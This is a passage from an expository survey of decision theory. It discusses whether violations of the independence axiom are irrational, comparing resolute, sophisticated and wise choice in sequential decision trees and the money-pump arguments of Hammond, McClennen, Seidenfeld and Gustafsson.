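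A tree-specific utility function does not ensure that the client will carry out the best plan. Once the coin has landed heads, the person who gives double weight to the chance of getting nothing would prefer the sure $30 to the gamble if they valued the two afresh. Gul and Lantto's decision maker keeps to the gamble because Gul and Lantto assume dynamic consistency, so their weaker requirement is useful only to someone who has a reason to assume it too.

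## McClennen and the dispute over sequential consistency

LaValle and Wapman's result concerns a method of calculation, so anyone who wants to use it to show that violating independence is irrational must also argue that a rational person would satisfy separability and dynamic consistency. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells a story from Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook that makes both requirements hard to reject. A person will draw a ball at 9:00 from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, they get a prize fixed in advance, and if it is white, they choose at 9:05 between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 they have to announce which of those two options they would take.

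Raiffa asks whether the choice at 9:05 would depend on the orange prize, and whether the announcement at 8:55 would differ from the choice at 9:05. Anyone who answers no to both cannot have Allais's preferences. The announcement amounts to a choice between dollar versions of A and B if orange pays $1 million, and between C and D if it pays nothing. A person who prefers A to B and D to C will announce the sure $1 million in the first case and the gamble in the second. If the orange prize doesn't affect their choice at 9:05, they must go back on one of these announcements.

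### Hammond's theorem and McClennen's conditions

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from conditions on behaviour in decision trees. He considered a rule specifying the acceptable moves at every node of every finite tree. The rule must treat each node like the start of a separate tree with the same continuation. It must also make acceptable behaviour depend only on the consequences of the available plans, whatever the tree's shape. Hammond proved that any such rule ranks lotteries in a complete and transitive order that satisfies independence. If the rule also satisfies continuity, a person who follows it maximizes expected utility.

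Hammond called the condition about consequences "consequentialism", which is confusing because many economists now use that word for separability. His condition is broader, and Wakker reads it as including both dynamic consistency and reduction. Someone who cares only about money can still violate it, for instance by committing to the gamble before the coin toss but taking the $30 after heads.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) answers Hammond by splitting his principle into smaller conditions. Lotito sets them out:

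- Simple reduction: if the only decision comes at the start of the tree, the person ranks the plans by their one-stage lotteries.
- Coincidence of normal and extensive form: the same plans are acceptable whether the person carries them out step by step or sets them going with a single choice at the start.
- Dynamic consistency: the person carries out a plan they found acceptable at the start.
- Separability, in the same sense as before.

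Independence follows in four steps. Suppose someone prefers P to Q when the choice stands alone. By separability, they also choose P over Q at a node they reach only if a fair coin lands heads, with R as the prize on tails. By dynamic consistency, the plan they found acceptable at the start was the one with P. By the coincidence condition, they would pick the same plan if they had to make a single choice before the toss. By simple reduction, they prefer ½P + ½R to ½Q + ½R.

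McClennen gives up separability and keeps the other three. He holds that a way of choosing should be judged by how well it serves the person who uses it, and that people who stick to their plans can do well by this standard without satisfying independence.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

The alternatives come from work on changing tastes, which the economist Robert Strotz began in 1956. Hammond's example from 1976 involves no risk. Someone would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted. But once they start, they will prefer to continue. A myopic chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned.

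The person with squared weights has a similar conflict in the coin-toss tree, where the plan with the gamble is better at the start but the sure $30 is better after heads. If they are myopic, they plan to gamble but take the $30 after heads. If they are sophisticated, they foresee this, rule out the plan with the gamble and settle for one worth $47.50 instead of $48.52. Rolling back finds this same plan. If they are resolute, they carry out the plan with the gamble even after heads. They get the plan that was best at the start, which rolling back would not have found.

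McClennen counts sophisticated choosers as dynamically consistent because they carry out the plan they adopt. He says they violate his coincidence condition instead, because they would pick the gamble if offered a single choice among whole plans. Wakker describes the same behaviour and differs only in terminology. He says sophisticated choosers give up dynamic consistency, by which he means choosing at the node what one would have committed to beforehand.

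Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, suggests a compromise that makes resolute choice easier to compute. The analyst assigns many different sets of probabilities to the events and rolls back the tree for each set by ordinary expected value. For each resulting plan, no other plan is sure to do better. The analyst then works back through the tree again, using the person's own criterion to choose among continuations that belong to one of these plans. The final plan may not be the best by that criterion, but it too has no alternative that is sure to do better.

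It is less clear why anyone would carry out a resolute plan. McClennen describes it as a "cooperative arrangement" between a person's present self and their later selves. In the coin-toss tree, though, the earlier self gains $1.02, while the later self, valuing the options afresh, gives up a sure $30 for a gamble worth $26.88 and gets nothing in return. Jaffray raises the same doubt and observes that game theory predicts sophisticated choice for selves who do not cooperate. He answers that successive selves share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

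### Where people change their minds

Wakker moves from a simple choice to its mixed version by changing one thing at a time, so that people who violate independence can find the step where their preference changes. The steps connect two choices his 26 subjects faced between $10 million and a chance of $50 million, first with the $10 million certain and then with both sums unlikely. In the first version, a box contains one of eleven blue cards, numbered 1 to 11, and the ticket for $50 million pays unless the card is number 11.

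| Change to the story | Condition that keeps the choice the same | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| The card came from a pack of 100, and any of the 89 red cards would have paid nothing | Separability | Machina, McClennen |
| The person must decide a minute before the draw | Dynamic consistency | Allais |
| The analyst draws this advance decision as the first node of the tree | Context independence | Perhaps regret theorists |
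| The person learns the card's colour and number at the same moment | Reduction | Segal |

The chain has five versions of the problem, with four changes between them. The 18 subjects who violated independence all switched in the same direction between the first version and the last. The other eight made the same choice in both.

That small test does not show at which step the 18 switched. Wakker reports that Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested similar steps separately and found that subjects violated dynamic consistency most often, and that an experiment by Busemeyer and colleagues from the same year had the same result. Resolute choosers would make the same choice before and after the draw, so this evidence counts against resolute choice as a description of how most people behave. It has no direct bearing on whether people would do better to choose resolutely.

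### Whether a risk already past can matter

Mark Machina defended a position close to McClennen's in 1989. He argued that a risk someone has "borne" is gone in the way a meal they have eaten is gone, but that it can still affect what they want next. In his model, the person considers the whole original lottery at every node. After heads, they still compare the plan worth $48.52 with the plan worth $47.50, counting the $100 they would have won on tails, and so take the gamble. Lotito treats this as substantially the same model as resolute choice, although McClennen's chooser takes the gamble because they resolved to, while Machina's takes it because the risk they ran has shaped what they now prefer.

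Wakker replies that an event the person knows did not happen cannot affect what is best now. He jokingly states separability as "Don't believe in ghosts." He allows the actual past to matter, since having seen a film is a good reason to choose a different one tonight. He also thinks dynamic consistency is the more natural condition to give up. Before the toss, it is at least psychologically plausible that the possibility of tails should affect how the person values what they would get on heads, but once the coin has landed heads, that possibility is gone.

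Wakker's condition applies only if nothing relevant has changed by the time the person reaches the node, a proviso he admits is somewhat circular. Machina's defence is easiest to accept if losing the $100 leaves the person disappointed or reckless, but if disappointment makes $30 feel different, the person faces a different choice and the case does not bear on separability. To reject separability itself, Machina has to say that the lost $100 matters even to someone who feels nothing about it.

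Wakker finds the same dispute in statistics. Suppose a researcher will accept at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. If a measurement has a standard normal error, the researcher should reject the hypothesis that the true value is zero only when the reading exceeds 1.65. Suppose instead that the instrument had an even chance of failing and showing zero. A cut-off of 1.28 then gives a 10% error rate when the instrument works but only 5% overall, and it detects real effects more often than 1.65 does. The theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which underlies standard hypothesis tests, therefore prescribes 1.28, even after the researcher sees that the instrument worked. In Wakker's terms, the theory satisfies dynamic consistency but violates separability.

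He counts it against the theory that researchers depart from it by choosing their tests after seeing the data. The example is less decisive than he suggests. A researcher who wants to know what this reading shows has no reason to care that the instrument might have failed, but a regulator who wants to limit false findings across many studies has reason to care about the whole procedure. However, the regulator is concerned with other cases that actually occur, whereas the person in the coin-toss tree may face only one toss.

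### Seidenfeld's charge against sophisticated choice

Sophisticated choosers avoid this argument because they satisfy separability. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, attacks them on other grounds. His opponents wanted to accommodate Allais's choices by dropping independence. Seidenfeld preferred to drop the ordering axiom, along the lines of a theory by the philosopher Isaac Levi, and argued that only dropping independence leads to incoherence in sequences of choices. The journal printed comments by McClennen and Hammond. According to the accompanying *Editors' Note*, McClennen would rather give up independence, and Hammond would give up neither axiom.

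Seidenfeld's argument relies on the substitution principle that an acceptable plan should remain acceptable if an analyst replaces an option at a later node with one the person finds equally good there. A variant of the coin-toss tree shows that sophisticated choosers violate it. Suppose the person must first choose between a sure $47 and the coin toss, which pays $100 on tails and offers a choice between the gamble and $20 on heads. They foresee taking the gamble, value the toss at $48.52, and accept it. Now replace the gamble with a sure $26.88, which they find equally good after heads. They would still choose it over the $20, but the toss is now worth only $45.16 to them, so they take the $47 instead.

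LaValle and Wapman's analyst makes the same replacement in rolling back a tree, and Seidenfeld cites their note. In *Ordering and Independence*, McClennen (1988) objected to Seidenfeld that the substitution principle begs the question when independence is in dispute. McClennen does not cite the note, but his objection applies to it as well. The objection has force because, once the person multiplies probabilities through the stages, allowing such replacements everywhere amounts to accepting Herstein and Milnor's version of the axiom.

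Seidenfeld then offered a separate proof of the substitution principle. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that the proof is invalid. The two were still debating it in 2000, when Rabinowicz examined in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* what it means for preferences to stay stable during a sequence of choices.

Rabinowicz's 1995 article, *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, also tries to combine foresight with resolve. His "wise" chooser looks ahead, as a sophisticated chooser does, but allows for the possibility that adopting a plan will change their later preferences. The plan to gamble is open to them if they predict that, having adopted it, they will want to gamble after heads, but not if they predict that they will still want the $30. The rational choice therefore depends on the person's psychology. Wise choice gives up separability where resolve works,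 and the match with the normal form where it does not.

### Paying for nothing

Other arguments for the independence axiom appeal to loss instead of consistency. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticizes Hammond's argument, then constructs a related one based on sure losses. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, generalizes an argument of Raiffa's to work out how much of the axiom such arguments can establish.

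Gustafsson's main tree, applied to the person with squared weights, begins with a coin toss. The person then chooses between two lotteries, each decided by a second toss, and can pay 50 cents to get the one they prefer.

| First toss | Lottery for an extra 50 cents | Free lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Even chance of $30 or nothing, worth $7.00 after the fee | Even chance of the gamble or nothing, worth $6.72 |
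| Tails | Even chance of the gamble or $100, worth $48.02 after the fee | Even chance of $30 or $100, worth $47.50 |

The person pays in both cases. At the start, this gives a one-in-four chance each of the $30, nothing, the gamble and the $100, but so does refusing in both cases. The person has therefore paid 50 cents for the same overall chances.

Gustafsson needs four principles to conclude that such preferences are irrational:

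- A person who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after some small reduction in all its prizes.
- At any node they can reach, a rational person does not follow a plan if they prefer the lottery that another available plan offers.
- If the outcomes of two lotteries can be paired so that each pair is equally likely and one lottery always has the better outcome, a rational person prefers that lottery.
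- Rational preferences never force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation.

Defenders of Allais's choices generally accept the principle about paired outcomes, so the argument does not assume what they deny. Resolute choosers reject the principle about plans. It requires a person to evaluate the options at a later node by their preferences between the lotteries that remain, which is separability again.

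Gustafsson can rule out some violations of independence with only the principle about plans and the last one. In the original coin-toss tree, the person prefers the plan with the gamble at the start but prefers the $30 after heads, so they break the principle whatever they do. But this shows only that someone who prefers P to Q must not prefer the mixture with Q to the mixture with P. Allais's choices need not involve such a reversal, because they leave open how the person ranks the simple options. All four principles together exclude Allais's choices.

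Even then, the argument does not establish the independence axiom, because it does not rule out a preference turning into a tie. Gustafsson illustrates this with a deliberately implausible theory that has good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. A lottery's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but mixing each evenly with a cancelling outcome gives two lotteries with a value of zero. The theory satisfies ordering and continuity and never reverses a preference, but it violates independence.

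LaValle and Wapman's version of the axiom is about ties, so Gustafsson needs further assumptions to derive it. The person must have complete and transitive preferences, and must prefer a lottery that is better in one outcome and no worse in the others. A small change in the prizes then turns any violation involving a tie into a reversal. Completeness is a substantial assumption. Gustafsson doubted in 2020 that an argument of this kind could support it, but later offered one in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

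### The answer to resolute choice

The 2022 book also describes a way to exploit people who look ahead. Before the toss in the original coin-toss tree, someone offers, for 50 cents, a fixed version of the plan that includes the gamble. A sophisticated chooser foresees taking the $30 after heads, so they value the tree at $47.50 and the fixed plan at $48.02 after the fee. They pay, and end up 50 cents poorer in every case than if they had followed the same plan for free. In effect, they have paid to avoid choosing after the coin lands, when they would know more.

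A sophisticated chooser can reply that the free plan was never available, because they would not have carried it out. Gustafsson grants that paying may be rational for someone with these preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because they make the free plan unavailable.

Resolute choosers escape the scheme by refusing the offer and taking the gamble after heads. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six explanations of why they take the gamble. If they still prefer the $30, all things considered, he finds it irrational to take the gamble, because the plan no longer serves what they want. If adopting the plan changes their preferences, they avoid exploitation only by abandoning the preferences that the argument was meant to show are irrational. If the plan makes them unable to take the $30, they have gained an option to bind themselves that was not in the original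 tree, and an exploiter could charge for it.

Or the person may value keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson argues that an overriding wish to be steadfast should already count among their ordinary preferences, so the outcome after heads becomes "the gamble, having kept to the plan". He considers it irrational to care about having kept to the plan, because the reasons for adopting it have lapsed. The remaining policy is to keep to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. This does not help here, because the person prefers the $30.

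Gustafsson's argument is most open to challenge where it restricts what people may rationally care about, which he acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Machina's chooser, who wants the gamble because of the risk they have run, is not acting against a preference or honouring a past decision. To show that this chooser is irrational, Gustafsson needs either separability or a judgement that the preference is unreasonable.

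Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, argues that the person in such cases cannot be shown to be irrational on the grounds that they serve their own ends badly. Thoma uses "separability" to mean Savage's sure-thing principle. The argument depends on whether a person's attitudes to lotteries are among their ends or only a guide to getting good outcomes.

If attitudes to lotteries are ends, then after heads the person wants the $30 more than the gamble, and taking it serves their ends at that moment, even though it conflicts with what they wanted before the toss. If only outcomes are ends, paying 50 cents for a plan they could have had for free is a clear failure. But then preferring the $30 after heads does not in itself give them a reason to take it, and they may set that preference aside and keep to the plan. Neither view requires them to adopt preferences that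 satisfy the sure-thing principle.

Thoma does not choose between the two views, but notes that treating attitudes to lotteries as ends has a serious drawback, because even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty then lack this kind of defence. Someone who wants to criticize a sure loss therefore has reason to prefer the view on which only outcomes count, and on that view resolute choice is permissible.
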